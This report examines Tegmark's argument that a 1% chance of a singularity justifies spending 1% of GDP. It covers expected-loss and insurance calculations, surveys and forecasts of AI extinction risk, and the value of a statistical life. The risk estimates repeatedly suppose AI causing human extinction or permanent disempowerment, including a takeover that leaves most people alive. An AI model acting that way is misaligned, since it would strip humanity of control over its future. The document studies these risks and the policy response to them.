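# How much to spend on studying and preventing an unlikely catastrophe: the argument for 1% of GDP

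## The argument that a 1% chance of a singularity warrants 1% of GDP

People routinely pay to guard against unlikely events, as homeowners do when they insure against fire. It is harder to decide how much to spend on guarding against an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often one happens, and nobody would be left to collect insurance. Economists usually start from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000. If the loss is the whole human future, even a small probability might justify spending a very large amount to prevent it.

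In 2013 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a technological singularity in our lifetime, it would be reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on the matter. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year.

### Tegmark's essay

Tegmark makes the proposal at the end of *Life As We Know It*, a short essay for Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman asks scientists and writers one question a year. The 2013 question, "What should we be worried about?", came from the historian of technology George Dyson. According to Edge's archive of press coverage (2013), his premise was that people worry too much where worrying does no good and too little about the things that deserve it. About 150 contributors replied.

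Tegmark compares the Earth to a spaceship whose crew spends, by his estimate, less than a millionth of its resources on avoiding asteroid strikes, overheating and other threats. He argues that our brains are particles obeying the laws of physics, and that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged into machines that compute better than a brain. He takes no firm position on when this might happen, and notes that many experts are sceptical while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it by 2030.

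Tegmark relies on two earlier writers for what would follow. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good observed that machines with superhuman intelligence could rapidly design even better machines. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, called this "intelligence explosion" the Singularity and argued that nobody could make reliable predictions beyond it. Some writers defined the term more broadly, which makes it easier to reach a probability of 1%. According to Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, as it stood in January 2013, Vinge also counted biological enhancement of humans and links between brains and computers among the possible routes.

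A singularity is not by definition a catastrophe. Tegmark thinks it might solve most of our problems, including mortality, and spread life through much of the observable universe, but it might also destroy everything we care about. He offers two tests for telling these outcomes apart, both based on parenthood. First, parents may be proud of a child who outdoes them if the child keeps the values they hold dear, but not if the child becomes a brilliant mass murderer. Second, few people mind the thought of humanity changing gradually over thousands of years, but many would hesitate to have even their dream child if doing so would kill them.

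Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machines can in principle surpass people at every task.
2. If they do, they could rapidly design better machines, and whoever or whatever controls them would quickly become the richest and most powerful actor in the world.
3. The result could be the best thing ever to happen to life on Earth, or the worst.
4. Experts agree neither on whether this will happen in our lifetime nor on whether we should want it, and their disagreement does not make it rational to do nothing.
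5. The chance of a singularity in our lifetime is at least 1%.
6. Study and deliberation can improve the outcome.
7. Where the stakes are this high, a chance of at least 1% justifies spending at least 1% of GDP.

Therefore society should spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do about it.

Tegmark argues for the first four. He only supposes the fifth, since he introduces the 1% chance with "if". He leaves the last two unstated, but the size of the budget depends almost entirely on them, so someone could accept all the essay's claims about physics, intelligence and power and still think $1 billion was enough.

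### What 1% of GDP comes to

Tegmark writes "our GDP" without saying whose. One percent of US GDP is about $330 billion a year, and 1% of world GDP, which is somewhere above $110 trillion, is more than $1.1 trillion. The US figure is estimated from the current-account deficit for the last quarter of 2025, which was $190.7 billion, or 2.4% of GDP. That implies an economy of about $31.8 trillion a year. In current dollars, GDP then grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the official release *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), and 8.0% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). The bureau's advance figure for the third quarter was 5.6%, as reported in The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026). This growth brings US GDP to roughly $33 trillion.

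He also does not say how often society should pay. GDP is a yearly figure, so the natural reading is 1% every year for as long as the risk lasts. On a looser reading, he wants a single payment worth 1% of one year's output. Over 50 years, the yearly payments would cost fifty times as much as the single one, before allowing for growth. The yearly reading better fits his comparison with present effort. Going from a millionth of the world's resources to a hundredth would multiply spending by ten thousand.

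### Three probabilities in one sentence

The 1% in Tegmark's sentence is the chance that a singularity comes. Two more probabilities have to enter before that figure can say anything about money. One is the chance that a singularity, if it comes, ends in catastrophe. The other is the chance that spending turns a bad outcome into a tolerable one. Multiplied together and then by the size of the loss, the three give the benefit to set against the cost:

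expected loss avoided = chance of a singularity × chance that it ends badly × chance that spending prevents the bad ending × size of the loss

Suppose that the chance of a singularity is 1%, that one singularity in ten would end badly, and that the programme would avert half of the bad endings. The chance that the money saves the world is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the chance falls below 1% when the other two factors are less than certain. A reader who takes Tegmark's sentence to mean "a 1% chance of catastrophe" has assumed that every singularity would end badly.

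Other writers of the time treated these matters separately. In a paper on the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value and a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously, and they ended with recommendations for making a controlled one more likely (Muehlhauser 2012). Such recommendations assume that people can change the odds, and Tegmark's argument depends on the same assumption, which he does not defend.

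The product also leaves out a possible gain, which would strengthen his argument. He worries about missing the best outcome as well as suffering the worst, and asks whether to work for or against a singularity. If research made a good singularity more likely, the research would be worth more than the loss it avoided. But a budget justified in this way could hasten the event it was meant to guard against, and whether that counts as a benefit depends again on the second probability.

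Tegmark asks for 1% of GDP for "studying the issue and deciding what to do about it", not for protective measures, which he could hardly specify at that stage. Such a study has value only if it leads someone to choose differently, which is what economists mean by the value of information. Acting on the findings would cost extra. The sum is also oddly large for study alone. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each researcher, equipment included, $330 billion would employ 660,000 people. His figure makes more sense as a budget for both understanding the risk and reducing it.

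### An insurance premium of 1%

A probability and a share of national income are different quantities, so a 1% chance of a singularity does not by itself imply spending 1% of GDP. An insurance calculation shows when the two percentages would be equal. The calculation is this report's, not Tegmark's, and it leaves out economic growth and any discounting of future losses.

If "our lifetime" means 50 years and the 1% is spread evenly over it, the chance in any one year is about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A fair insurance premium equals the expected loss, so if a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 50 years of GDP, the yearly premium is 0.02% × 50, or 1% of GDP.

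Tegmark's figure can therefore be derived, but only if the catastrophe destroys as many years of output as there are in the period over which the risk is spread. Under that condition the percentages also match for other small probabilities, so a 2% chance over the lifetime would support spending 2% of GDP a year. Someone who counted only the output lost within the 50 years would get a premium of 0.5%, half Tegmark's figure, because a catastrophe that is equally likely in every year strikes, on average, halfway through and destroys 25 years of output.

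A larger valuation of the loss raises the premium. Valuations of life based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death can put the loss at something like 180 years of income. The premium is then 0.02% × 180, or 3.6% of GDP a year, which is well above Tegmark's minimum of 1%.

Both results, 1% and 3.6%, assume that every singularity is a catastrophe and that the money removes the whole risk. The table relaxes those assumptions while keeping the chance of a singularity at 1% over 50 years. Dollar amounts are for the United States.

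| Share of singularities that end in catastrophe | Share of that risk the money removes | Yearly premium if the loss is 50 years of GDP | Yearly premium if the loss is 180 years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1% ($330 billion) | 3.6% ($1.2 trillion) |
| Half | All | 0.5% ($165 billion) | 1.8% ($590 billion) |
| One in ten | Half | 0.05% ($17 billion) | 0.18% ($59 billion) |
| One in ten | One in ten | 0.01% ($3.3 billion) | 0.036% ($12 billion) |

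The third row would give 1% of GDP if the loss were worth 1,000 years of output. That figure is not absurd for the end of humanity, particularly if one counts people not yet born, but it is a claim about value that needs its own defence. The row would also give 1% if the loss stayed at 50 years of output and the chance of a singularity were about 20%.

"Premium" is also a loose term for this sum. Fire insurance compensates a household after a fire but doesn't prevent the fire, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. The figures in the table are therefore the most it would be worth paying for prevention on these assumptions, if the buyer weighs losses strictly by their expected value. A government that could get the same reduction in risk for a tenth of the price should pay the lower price.

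### The reception in 2013

Tegmark's fellow contributor Bruce Sterling, a science-fiction writer, said in his answer on Edge (2013) that the singularity was an ageing science-fiction notion and was not happening. He gave it about as much weight as a landing of Martian tripods. He said that computer hardware was not accelerating beyond control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. "A Singularity has no business model," he wrote, and no powerful group wanted to bring one about. Google had just hired Kurzweil, but Sterling argued that a commercial firm would not finance the end of the human era.

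Sterling is disputing the fifth premise. He thinks the chance is far below 1%, and he does not say what society should do if it were 1%. His reasons are too weak to justify his confidence, though. The absence of symptoms in 2013 is evidence about the next few years, but Tegmark was asking about a lifetime. Good's mechanism does not require self-awareness, only machines that are good at designing machines. Commercial pressure could also lead towards a singularity without anyone wanting one, since each firm need only want a more capable product than its rival's. Companies are now clearly interested in AI. The Ritz Herald reported that computers and related technology tied to AI infrastructure led the growth in American business spending on equipment in the third quarter of 2026. This does not establish that a singularity is coming, and Sterling has remained doubtful. A forum post, *Bruce Sterling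 on the AI mania of 2023*, paraphrases him as expecting a hangover instead. But "no business model" is no longer a good reason to put the chance near zero.

The proposed cost also drew mockery. According to Edge's press list (2013), the technology site Ars Technica ran an item on 24 January 2013 headlined *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"*. Its author, a self-described perennial sceptic about superhuman AI, sided with Sterling. The $400 billion figure is puzzling, because 1% of GDP would then have been about $160 billion for the United States or more than $700 billion for the world.

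Whichever base we use, the joke depends on the probability. Sterling gave no number, but suppose he would have put the chance at one in a million over 50 years. If the loss were 50 years of GDP, the premium would be a millionth of GDP, or about $33 million a year for the United States today, and $400 billion would be ridiculous. Someone who accepted a 1% chance would have to object instead to the value placed on the loss or to the assumption that the money would do any good.

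Other sceptics also focused on whether the machines would come. The philosopher Andy Clark, a contributor to the same collection, denied that AI would soon match and then rapidly outpace human understanding. His one reservation is in the title of Clark (2013), *Super-A.I.s Won't Rule The World (Unless They Get Culture First)*. The philosopher Huw Price had made a case close to Tegmark's in the *New York Times*. He argued that the danger made a singularity important, whether or not it was likely enough to merit study for its own sake. Price was founding a centre at Cambridge for the study of existential risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, and the founders said that, given the stakes, the difficulty of assessing such risks was itself a cause for concern. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, replied to Price as someone who had spent months trying to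 build an AI algorithm, and said that he was "not remotely worried". Daily experience of how badly the programs work is evidence about the near term, but it is a poor guide to whether the chance over 50 years is 1% or 0.01%, a hundredfold difference in the premium.

In 2025, the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a formal cost-benefit model of spending to reduce existential risk from AI. According to the investment newsletter *Preventing the terminator scenario*, he too began with insurance, and with how much a government should be willing to pay to slightly reduce one person's risk of death.

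## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

No existential catastrophe has happened yet, so the nearest evidence is the record of smaller accidents, which is little help. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but as the blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that trend would describe current technology, and the worry is about future systems. Whoever sets the budget therefore has to rely on judgment. They can survey many researchers, question a smaller panel of experienced forecasters, or break the problem into steps and estimate each one.

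### Surveys of researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake. The survey asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

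A year earlier, 1,321 researchers had answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median then doubled to 10%, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that far. The question also has no end date, which makes the answers hard to apply to a yearly budget.

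In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about the danger in another way. It told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would one day exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That mean is little more than half the 16.2% from the other question, although assuming that such machines will arrive should normally raise the estimated risk. The same survey can therefore support an estimate of either 9% or 16%. The two events are not identical, since weaker AI might also disempower humanity, and having to split 100% five ways may have lowered the answers.

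Researchers mention the danger far less when nobody prompts them. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from Responsible AI UK, reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. This does not contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks that survey's questions promote the idea of an existential threat, and he told Scientific American that he declined to take part (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

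AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned questions at random, and that 97% and 95% of respondents answered the two types of question that mentioned extinction. So worry about AI did not determine who answered those questions, but it may have affected who took the survey, since nine in ten of the people invited did not reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question before the discussion began.

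Individual experts' figures are even harder to use. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), quoted him correctly but wrote "this decade" in its summary, which would shorten the period to about four years. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated horizon, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the three estimates would mix probabilities with different time horizons and conditions.

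Agreement can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, possibly including the surveys, so their answers are hardly 241 independent opinions.

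### Forecasting panels

Panels use fewer people and ask more of them. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, tried to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) as a reason not to trust any of them.

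More discussion did not close the gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in 2023. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

The institute's newest figures come from a panel it questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, directly caused by AI. If AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the experts' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the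 estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

The estimated probability of a catastrophe depends on how bad an event must be to count as one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But their examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than a third of what Tegmark's budget would cost the United States in one year. It would therefore be a serious mistake to set a budget by multiplying that 10% by the value of the whole human future.

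| Event | Period | Group | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Experts, 2026 panel | 62% |
| The same event | By 2050 | Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 70% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, rapid progress | By 2100 | Experts, 2026 panel | 10% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, slow progress | By 2100 | Experts, 2026 panel | 2% |
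| Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% |
| Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Experts, 2022 tournament | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% |

### Separating the arrival of advanced AI from its outcome

Most of the figures above already combine the probability that advanced AI arrives with the probability that it goes wrong. Tegmark's 1% covers only its arrival. Replacing that 1% with one of the combined figures, and then multiplying by the probability of a bad outcome, would count the probability of a bad outcome twice.

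In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley cite two estimates of existential risk from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120 and a 20% chance of causing existential catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 10%. Joseph Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that plans, strategises and outperforms people in important domains. He puts the overall existential risk from such systems at more than 10%, which implies a risk of more than about 15% if building them does become possible and affordable.

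On these views, the probability that advanced AI will arrive is far above 1%. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds only by 2098. Machines could match people and then improve only slowly, so these are not quite forecasts of a singularity. But anyone who accepts these figures will find Tegmark's supposition modest, and will have more reason to argue about whether advanced AI would end in catastrophe.

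The institute's two scenarios can also be combined into one estimate. If rapid progress has a 30% chance and progress is otherwise slow, the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

Breaking an argument into more detailed steps can easily make any outcome look improbable. Six steps that each look 80% likely multiply to only 26%. The estimate for each step has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, which often makes that step more likely.

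### Converting a century's risk into a decade's

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%.

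They then assume that the risk is the same in every decade. If it is x, the chance of getting through ten decades is (1 − x)¹⁰, which equals 83% when x ≈ 1.85%. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Allowing for the roughly 6.45% of Americans who will die of something else during the decade reduces this to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley say this is ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident, and use it to argue for much more public spending on prevention.

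Some of the inputs are debatable. One is the assumption that every full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, although Shulman himself expects fewer deaths than the cited study does. Leaving out nuclear war lowers the estimated risk for the century from 17% to 12.7%. Ord's 10% for AI covers any permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, including a takeover that left most people alive and so added little to anyone's risk of death. The estimate also omits pandemics that would kill billions but allow humanity to recover, and including them would raise it.

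A 10% risk from AI alone over a century converts to about 1.05% a decade, or 0.105% a year. That yearly rate is about five times the one implied by Tegmark's 1% over 50 years, and it is already a probability of catastrophe.

The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. Shulman and Thornley admit in a note that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, though they expect society to be better prepared by then. The 2026 panel gave forecasts for three dates, which allows a rough test of the assumption. In the table below, the constant-rate rows spread the experts' figure for 2100 evenly over the period from mid-2026.

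| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, median expert | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress, constant rate | 0.6% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Slow progress, median expert | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Slow progress, constant rate | 0.12% | 0.7% | 2% |

If progress is rapid, the experts expect the risk to come earlier than a constant rate implies. If progress is slow, they expect less risk before 2030 and more between 2030 and 2050. In each case, the constant rate is off by a factor of about one and a half, which is small compared with the disagreement about the level of risk.

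Spreading the risk evenly over the century is a much worse approximation for anyone who expects the danger soon. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is about ten times the ten-year risk implied by Ord's estimate for the century. If a 10% risk fell entirely within the next ten years, it would be about 1% a year for that decade and zero afterwards. With a budget spread evenly over the century, nine-tenths of the money would be spent after the danger had passed.

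### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all these calculations at the first step. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction by AI. The first is to count similar past events, but there have been none. The second is to derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

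Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is no reason to trust someone's estimate of a rare risk, because it cannot show whether that person exaggerates such risks. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never reports anything below 1%. The second is wrong only about events with a probability below 1%, and those hardly affect the scores. Telling the two apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk tend to be too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

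They are concerned with political legitimacy as well as accuracy, and conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a number it cannot explain to them. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Molly Hickman, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI, and that numbers can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. This accountability is more useful for forecasts of the next few years than for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the ones that came true. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the better objection that if nobody knows the risk, policies should also do some good in case it is high. A rule that approves only policies that would be worthwhile at negligible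 risk sets the budget as though the probability were zero, which is also an estimate without evidence.

Bans need the most justification. A research programme costing $330 billion a year takes a lot of money from taxpayers, but it leaves them free to build and use AI. A government that declines to estimate the probability of catastrophe will still spend some amount, and that amount makes sense only under some assumption about how large the risk is.

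One way to avoid false precision is to start by finding the probability at which a decision would change, as a risk analyst suggests in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter. Suppose a programme costs 1% of GDP a year and halves the risk of a catastrophe worth 50 years of GDP. It breaks even when the yearly risk is 0.04%, or about 2% over 50 years. The 2022 superforecasters' estimates are well below that threshold and many AI researchers' estimates are above it, so whether the programme is worth funding depends on whose estimates are right. A programme that cost 0.01% of GDP and removed a tenth of the risk would break even at only about 0.1% over 50 years, and even the superforecasters' median estimate would justify it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) also recommends that policymakers use tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

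Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Setting a budget requires an estimate of the risk if the programme does not go ahead. That is simple enough for an asteroid, but AI companies already try to make their products controllable, and respondents rarely say how much of that work they have assumed. Of two people who both answer 5%, one may expect little danger and little effort to prevent it, while the other expects great danger and a largely successful response, and extra money would achieve different things in the two cases.

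### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A sceptic might accept that estimates are unreliable and still say that the true risk is obviously far below 1%. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), give a reason to doubt very low numbers. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the chance if the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

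P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Their main example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that the disaster would have a 1% chance if this argument contained one. The chance that the argument is mistaken and the disaster happens is then one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the argument's own estimate, so the quality of the argument matters more than the number it produces.

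This makes it hard to defend an estimate of one in a billion for AI, where arguments are much less secure than in physics. But it does not establish a minimum of 1%. For that, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be at least 1%. A sceptic who admits a 20% chance of being wrong gets 1% if they would then put the risk at 5%, but only 0.2% if they would then put it at 1%. The formula does not determine which of these risks is right, because finding a flaw in an argument that a disaster is unlikely does not show how likely the disaster is.

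A universal floor of 1% would also give implausible results. If someone invented 100 unrelated catastrophes and gave each a 1% chance this century, the chance of at least one would be 63%. So the argument supports a floor above zero that depends on the subject, and leaves open whether very small probabilities should count in a decision at all. Someone who is 99% sure of doom also has to allow for a mistake, which lowers the estimate.

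### When the average is enough

Suppose a budget-setter thinks the true risk over 50 years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The average is 5.05%. For a single decision about a programme of fixed cost and known effect, that average is the only probability the budget-setter needs, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

The probability used to set the budget has to be the ordinary average of the possible values. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Readers of the essay disputed his use of the geometric mean, which multiplies numbers and takes a root instead of adding and dividing. The geometric mean of 10% and 0.1% is 1%, a fifth of the ordinary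 average. It may be a sensible way to merge different people's opinions, but once the budget-setter has settled on the chance of each possibility, using it would leave out most of the expected loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of a wide range, when the median might better express what they believe. The mean is the right number for setting a budget, provided the range is reasonable. This doesn't justify using the mean of a survey, which gives every respondent equal weight whether or not they have thought about the question.

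The spread matters when the risk affects how effective the spending is. Suppose the programme would remove only a tenth of the risk if the risk is 10%, because the problem is then very hard, and half of it if the risk is 0.1%. Multiplying the average risk by the average share removed gives a reduction of about 1.5 percentage points, but calculating the reduction in each case and then averaging gives about 0.5.

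Uncertainty about the risk also matters when converting a risk per decade into a risk per century. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% a decade or zero, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 45%. Compounding the average of 10% a decade gives 65%, which is too high because it ignores the even chance that the risk is zero in every decade.

Uncertainty about the probability also matters when the government can learn more before committing the money. At an average risk of 5.05%, the programme that costs 1% of GDP and halves the risk is worth funding. If a study could show that the true risk was only 0.1%, the government could cancel the programme and save $330 billion a year. If the government already knew that the risk was exactly 5.05%, the study would not change its decision.

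## Putting a value on what would be lost

The size of the loss is as hard to settle as its probability, because it depends on whose losses count. Economists have a standard way to put a dollar value on the deaths of people now alive, and US agencies routinely use it to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. But extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and giving their lives full weight can raise the figure so much that almost any budget looks small.

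### The value of a statistical life

Agencies estimate how much money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, then scale that amount up to one expected death avoided. The result is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which does not measure what a particular person's life is worth. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, uses the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, the reduction prevents one death among them, and together they would pay $10 million for it, so the VSL is $10 million.

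Most of the evidence comes from wages and surveys. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need similar skills, so economists compare many jobs and estimate how much of the difference in pay reflects the danger. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for an extra $1,000 a year, the implied VSL is again $10 million. In surveys, researchers ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies tend to rely on surveys. Wage estimates can mislead because workers may misjudge the danger of their jobs, and because the people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs. Survey answers can mislead because respondents never have to pay the amounts they state.

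The US Department of Transportation puts the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million for deaths avoided in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026). The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts then update. Shulman and Thornley put the updated figure at about $12.2 million for 2021.

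Medical researchers often use much lower values. Many in the United States cite $50,000 per year of healthy life as the threshold for funding a treatment. Shulman and Thornley object that this number has no principled basis and that updating it for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would raise it above $100,000. Even at $100,000 a year, the life of an American with 44 years left would be worth $4.4 million, less than a third of DOT's figure.

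Agencies also disagree about when to use the method. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, arguing that its earlier practice gave the public "false precision and confidence", according to Harvard Law School's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), answers the agency point by point and defends the VSL as the best method available. Draft guidance from the Consumer Product Safety Commission would have doubled the adult figure for children, an approach for which the economist Kip Viscusi saw "no sound rationale", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Children make up a little over a fifth of Americans, so doubling their VSL would raise the value of preventing a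 catastrophe that killed everyone by about a fifth, which is small compared with the threefold range in the health department's own estimates.

### A 1% risk of death for everyone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) multiplies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000 per person. US GDP per person is around $85,000, so by this estimate an average American would give up more than a year's output to remove the risk. Newer figures make the result larger. The US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million raises the payment to $142,000. GDP of about $33 trillion shared among some 340 million people is about $97,000 each, so the payment is nearly a year and a half of output.

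The $100,000 looks less strange when compared with a person's income over many years instead of one. The 1% risk applies to the whole of a person's remaining life, which Jones puts at perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per head. The sum would also be smaller if only one singularity in ten would kill everyone, since removing Tegmark's 1% chance of a singularity would then be worth $10,000 a person.

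Jones often expresses the same $10 million as 180 years of consumption, because Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023. It equals about 118 years of GDP per head. The choice of measure changes any budget stated as a share of GDP. The yearly premium of 3.6% calculated earlier assumed 180 years of GDP, and it falls to 2.4% with 118 years.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation. They consider measures that would lower the risk of a global catastrophe within ten years by 0.1 percentage points. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million a life, the bottom of DOT's range for 2021, they are worth $1.27 trillion before any discounting.

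### How far the figure will stretch

The value of a statistical life applies to small changes in risk, and EPA warns against reading it as a price for certain death. EPA says its rules typically cut a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones's 1% risk is ten times that. If the same rate applied up to certain death, Americans would each pay $10 million to avoid extinction. The total would be $3,400 trillion, or about 100 years of GDP, which is more than they could pay.

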